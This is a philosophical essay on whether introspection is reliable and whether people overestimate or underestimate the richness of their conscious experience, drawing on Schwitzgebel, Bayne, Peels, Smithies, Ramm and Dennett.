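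### Emotion, thought and changes of mind

Schwitzgebel asks whether joy always feels much the same, or is sometimes a thrill, sometimes visceral and sometimes in the head. He also asks whether emotional experience is just the feeling of bodily arousal, as James seems to have thought, or something more. Most people he has asked can't answer as easily as they could say how many wheels a car has, even though they have felt emotions all their lives.

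In his other example, his wife says he seems angry at having to do the dishes again. He looks for anger, finds none and says so, but he thinks he is usually wrong in such cases: "My wife reads my face better than I introspect." This example is weaker than the questions about joy because, as Ramm (2016) points out in *Dimensions of Reliability in Phenomenal Judgment*, the anger may not have been conscious, or may have started when she mentioned it.

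Disagreement about thought is harder to explain away. In 2002 a group of philosophers of mind spent a week of a summer seminar on whether thinking has an experiential character of its own, beyond the images, inner speech and feelings that come with it. At the end, 17 said that it does and eight said that it doesn't. (Schwitzgebel recalls that he was one of two who said they didn't know.) They could presumably examine their own thinking at any time that week. If their minds are broadly alike, at least eight of the 25 who took a side were wrong about something that happened in them constantly.

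He also cites people who told him that a square foot of desk looked sharp and then took it back. In all these cases people either make mistakes or can't answer, and he counts both as failures of introspection, just as a secretary can be unreliable by doing the work badly or by not doing it.

Perhaps nobody was wrong, and people's experience differs as much as their reports do. Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe because people are so similar in other ways. Feet can be bony or fat, but they all have much the same structure, and people who disagree about how much of a desk looks sharp don't have correspondingly different eyes. The argument is now weaker for mental imagery, since the pupils of people with aphantasia respond differently to imagined light. It still seems strong for the seminar, because there is no known difference in ability or behaviour between the two groups of philosophers.

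Or perhaps introspection changes experience, so that people were right each time they answered. If so, those who changed their minds about the desk must have missed a large change in their own experience while they were attending to it. Their reports would also be weak evidence about experience that nobody is examining.

### Wrong often, or wrong in one direction

Even if Schwitzgebel is right that introspection is unreliable, it doesn't follow that people overestimate their experience. Suppose the region everyone sees clearly is 10 degrees wide. Four people who say 2, 6, 14 and 18 degrees are all wrong, but their average is exactly right. Four who say 28, 29, 31 and 32 nearly agree with one another, but they all overestimate by about 20 degrees. Disagreement is evidence that people are unreliable, but neither disagreement nor agreement is evidence about whether they overestimate.

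The vote at the seminar shows that disagreement is little help in determining whether introspection overestimates or underestimates experience. Either thinking has an experiential character of its own and eight philosophers overlooked a whole class of their experiences, or it doesn't and 17 reported a kind of experience they never had.

Reports of dreams raise the same difficulty. Peels reproduces figures that Schwitzgebel collected from questionnaires. Between 17% and 29% of people said they dreamed in colour in three surveys from 1933 to 1953, when most films were black and white. The figures were 74% in 1991 and 81% in 2003. Dreams probably hadn't changed that much, which means many people in at least one period were wrong. People woken during REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid, mostly reported colour, but these studies began only in the 1960s. If these reports are right, the earlier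 generation underestimated the colour in its dreams. Peels objects that dream questionnaires test memory, not introspection. This is fair, but the objection applies equally to many of people's general beliefs about their inner lives.

Reports can also be inconsistent without being biased in either direction. Peels describes an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Marcel in which people reported whether they felt that a faint light had come on. They answered by blinking, pressing a button and saying yes, and their answers often conflicted on a single trial. In other blocks of trials, they guessed instead. The table gives the later blocks of reports, with d′ and c calculated from the percentages.

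| Way of answering | Yes when the light came on | Yes when it didn't | d′ | c | d′ when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blink | 78% | 30% | 1.3 | −0.12 | 2.0 |
| Button | 68% | 33% | 0.9 | −0.01 | 1.8 |
| Speech | 58% | 40% | 0.5 | +0.03 | 1.5 |

The spoken reports were poor, but the criterion was close to zero throughout, so people weren't inclined to claim too many lights or too few. Peels also doubts that the results show unreliable introspection. The light was hard to see, and getting ready to blink may have helped people see it. If so, the way people answered changed their experience, and each report could still have been correct.

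### Are the hard cases special?

Bayne (2015), in *Introspective Insecurity*, accepts that introspection is insecure in some areas, but not in general. Schwitzgebel complains that optimists about introspection bias the argument by using only severe pains and bright colours as examples. Bayne replies that using only emotion, thought and imagery biases it too. To generalise from either set of examples, one would need to know what makes introspection difficult in the hard cases.

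He suggests that Schwitzgebel's questions about emotion may not have definite answers. If the experiences that go with boredom, anxiety and irritation overlap, a person who can't say which they are feeling may be introspecting well but using the wrong categories. The seminar's dispute may be partly about how to use the word "experience", which one side is willing to apply to things that are nothing like sights or sounds and the other is not.

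Schwitzgebel had considered the verbal explanation. He asks readers to think of the Prince of Wales, set aside any images or words, and see whether anything is left. He doesn't find the answer obvious, and it doesn't seem to him that he is puzzled about a word. But two people might find the same thing left over and disagree about whether to call it an experience, so the exercise can't rule out Bayne's explanation.

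Bayne's most useful proposal is that introspective judgements are generally more secure when a judgement about the world supports them. Someone who judges that they have an experience of a red tomato is usually also ready to judge that there is a red tomato in front of them. Bayne calls the first judgement "scaffolded" because the second supports it. A judgement about an imagined tomato has no such support, so he calls it "freestanding".

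This fits imagery and emotion, but scaffolding can also mislead. A desk has sharp edges all over, and someone who relies on their judgement about the desk to describe their experience will say that the experience is sharp all over too. This is the stimulus error, and Schwitzgebel suspects that people make it all the time. He knows that his burrito contains cheese better than he knows how it tastes to him, and when he calls the taste "cheesy" he may partly be inferring that from the cheese.

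If people infer their experience from what they know about the world, there is reason to expect them to overestimate how much visual detail they experience, because a scene nearly always contains more detail than anyone can take in at once. Nothing similar would lead them to overstate how thinking feels.

Bayne also argues that if mismatches between introspection and perception count against introspection, matches should count in its favour, and most everyday reports do match. But someone who described a tomato without examining their experience of it would also give a matching report. The matches are therefore good evidence that people perceive accurately, but weaker evidence that they introspect accurately.

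### Do the experiments test introspection at all?

Peels thinks first-person reports mostly don't show that introspection overestimates the richness, density and order of experience. He counts a judgment as introspective only if it is about the person's own current or just-past states, which excludes people's predictions about whether they would notice changes.

Peels's defence works less well for the clear region, because Schwitzgebel asked people about their experience while they were having it. Peels grants that most people seem to believe they see a wide area clearly at once. He replies that this belief is about the exact timing of experiences that follow one another several times a second. He says that nobody claims introspection is reliable about that, and that people who consider the matter in detail realise they don't have the evidence. But if people have to be this careful to get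 it right, their unguarded descriptions are unreliable, and those are the ones that researchers say are inflated.

Smithies argues in *On the Unreliability of Introspection* that errors about experience can also be compatible with a special kind of justification. He holds that an experience itself justifies a person in believing that they have it. In his example, someone threatens you with a red-hot poker and then touches your neck with an ice cube, and you believe that you feel burning heat. On his view, you were justified in believing that your neck felt cold, because it did, but you did not base your belief on the feeling. He contrasts this with a convincing visual illusion, where the experience itself supports a false belief about the world.

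Smithies accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that people are unreliable about their own experience. If people constantly feel their feet in their shoes, he says, they have justification for believing it even if they can't use that justification. Perhaps, he adds, it is most sensible for them to suspend judgement. His theory may preserve the old idea that people have a special relation to their own minds. But when one person reports the feeling and another denies it, a researcher can't tell which of them is using their justification.

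### The same limits as perception

Ramm argues that people misjudge their experience for the same reasons they misjudge the world. They don't attend to the right thing, they can keep only about four items in mind, or they lack the concepts they need. A person who can't describe the shifting patterns they see with their eyes closed would do little better at describing a fireworks display. A teacher can point to an opal to show a pupil the colour turquoise, but can't make the pupil feel tenderness on demand, so people learn finer distinctions between colours than between feelings.

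Ramm distinguishes two meanings of "unreliable". Introspection might depend on a faulty process of its own, or it might be wrong more often than perception. He argues only against the first. His best evidence is that attention to one's own mind and attention to the world interfere with each other. People absorbed in their thoughts walk into street poles, and distraction makes pain feel weaker, which would be odd if the two used separate supplies of attention.

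If he is right, training should help. As a rough guide, the most trustworthy reports would be those about intense, steady experiences that the person is attending to and has the right concepts for. Reports about faint, unattended or fleeting experiences would be among the least trustworthy, and these are the experiences the rich and thin views disagree about.

The causes of error Ramm identifies also seem likely to produce both overestimates and underestimates. Someone who can hold only four items in mind, or who lacks words for a feeling, will leave things out of a report. He does think attention helps explain why people overlook how blurred the edge of vision is, since they seldom attend to something there without also looking at it.

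Ramm's second explanation is that people are right about the clear region. A burning torch swung in a circle looks like a ring of fire, although the flame is only ever in one place at a time. A desk may look sharp all over in the same way when the eyes are free to move. Schwitzgebel's exercise with the book cover counts against this, because people noticed unsharp parts even though their eyes were free to roam. Ramm could answer that thinking about the unsharp parts made them stand out. People also carry little detail from one fixation to the next, which makes it less likely that the brain joins views of the desk as it joins the positions of the torch.

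### An experience people deny

In an experiment that Peels describes, Rosenblum, Gordon and Jarquin (2000) found that sighted students could detect a silent object by sound, as bats do, which most people would say they can't. The 26 students wore blindfolds and made sounds to locate a flat piece of wall 0.9 to 3.7 metres away. They had six seconds, either standing still or walking. The experimenters then took the wall away, and the students walked to where they thought it had been. After 20 practice trials with feedback, they walked further when the wall had been further away. The distances they walked varied by about half a metre wherever the wall had been, which is a lot for the nearest position and not much for the furthest.

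Schwitzgebel and Michael Gordon, one of the three experimenters, argued in the same year that this ability is a normal part of perception and that using it involves conscious experience. If so, people who deny having this experience are wrong about their own hearing and underestimate how much they experience.

Peels has three replies. First, people who say they can't echolocate hold a general belief about human abilities, which they didn't reach by introspection. Second, they don't hold a separate belief, on each occasion, that they aren't having an echo experience. Third, there may be no distinct echo experience for them to overlook. They hear their own voice, and their brains may use some property of the sound to locate the wall.

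The first two replies are convincing about what people say before they try it. The third is the most important, but the experiment can't settle it, because finding a wall by sound shows what information people have, not what it is like to use it. If there is an experience, though, people probably underestimate it for the same reason that they overestimate how much of a desk's detail they see. In both cases they infer their experience from what they know about the world. They conclude that they don't hear walls because they know walls are silent, just as they conclude that they see the desk's detail because they know it is there.

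### Finer questions and the checking problem

Kim and Chong would blame crude questions for much of introspection's apparent unreliability, since reports match performance better when people can give graded answers. This is a good reply to anyone whose evidence of overestimation is claims that people make only when they can't give a graded answer.

They also propose that people should be good at this because they learn through ordinary action which experiences go with which abilities. For example, someone sees a cup clearly enough to expect to pick it up, reaches for it, and adjusts if they miss. Schwitzgebel says nearly the opposite, that people become overconfident about their experience because nobody ever corrects them. Both could be right, since missing the cup corrects a belief about what one can do with what one sees, but not a belief about how the cup looked.

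People's knowledge of their own vision has gaps. For example, they don't notice that their vision gets worse faster above and below the point of gaze than to the sides. They can also fail to notice that fine detail is missing when several faces appear at once.

The match between reports and performance is evidence that the reports describe experience correctly only if performance is a good guide to experience. But researchers first accepted performance as a guide because people who perform well usually say that they saw something, so this check on the reports already relies on reports.

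The same is true of brain measures. Suppose researchers find a brain response that occurs when people say they see a patch of light and not when they say they don't, and then find the same response in people who deny having seen a gorilla. Either those people experienced the gorilla and wrongly denied it, or the response can occur without experience. The researchers linked the response to experience by trusting reports, so they can't use it to overrule the denials without some reason to trust the reports about the light more. Kim and Chong accept a version of this. They say that researchers should judge brain measures that don't need reports by how closely they agree with the measures that people intuitively connect with experience.

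Critics of introspection face the checking problem too. Failing to read a playing card at the edge of vision doesn't by itself show that the edge looks blurred. Bayne points out that the evidence for blur comes from people holding the card there, who say they don't see it in sharp detail. So Schwitzgebel's argument against one introspective judgement relies on another.

Such a circle can sometimes be escaped. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold, and later used them to show that the same water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other. They could do this because different thermometers agreed with one another when the two hands didn't. Reports of mental images may be open to the same kind of check, since vividness ratings, pupil responses and binocular rivalry tend to agree. Reports of unattended experience are much harder to check.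 In the inattention experiments, people who denied noticing anything gave a different answer when made to guess, and there is no third measure to settle which answer is right.

### Reports as evidence of belief

Dennett avoids the problem by treating reports about experience only as evidence of what people *believe* about it. In the method he calls heterophenomenology, researchers record the reports and try to explain the beliefs without assuming that they are true, just as an anthropologist can study a village's belief in a forest spirit without assuming that the spirit exists.

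This method can fully accommodate many of the findings about experience. Researchers can ask why students rate their chance of noticing a change so highly, or why people say on questionnaires that they talk to themselves most of the time, and then test the answers.

The method can't establish whether the beliefs are correct. For example, a person may say that a square foot of desk looks sharp to them all at once, and a researcher may explain that they believe this because every part they look at becomes sharp. That explanation works equally well whether the whole square foot looked sharp or only a thumbnail's width did. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact the method allows and still disagree about whether the person overestimated how much of the desk looked sharp.

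Dennett might reply that there is no fact about how the desk looked beyond what the person believes about it, as he says of the spot that seems to change colour as it moves across a screen. If so, nobody, including Dennett, can say that people overestimate how rich their experience is, only that they overestimate how much they take in.

### Can people be wrong about how things seem?

Dennett calls introspection unreliable but gives people complete authority over how things seem to them. Peels finds this remarkable, since how things seem to someone is itself an experience.

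Some judgements about one's own mind, such as "I am thinking", are true whenever anyone makes them. Schwitzgebel compares this to using flags to signal that one is holding two flags. Such judgements are true however the person arrived at them, so their truth is not evidence that introspection is reliable. A judgement such as "my vision is clear 100 degrees from the centre" can be false.

Some people may be wrong even about whether they have visual experience. People with Anton's syndrome are blind but believe they can see. Smithies cites a defence of the view that they have no visual experience and falsely report that they do, which would be an extreme overestimate. Or they may have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight, in which case they are wrong about the source of their experience but not about having it.

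Peels suggests that ordinary perceivers may be wrong to think that they have all their visual experiences at once, but right that it *phenomenally seems* to them that they do. This compromise is hard to make work. If "phenomenally seems" describes their experience, then everything does look clear to them at once, and they were right about that too. If it only expresses their opinion, the opinion may be false.

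On the view that nobody can be wrong about how things seem at the moment, "overestimate" could still mean several things:

- People could overrate an ability, such as noticing changes.
- They could overrate how much information about a scene reaches their brain or stays there.
- They could be wrong about their experience at other times, for example about how often they talk to themselves.

If people are answering about the desk in front of them, none of these descriptions fits the clear region. Someone who defends the infallibility of introspection has to say that the desk looked sharp all over when people first answered, and no longer did a few minutes later, when they took that answer back.
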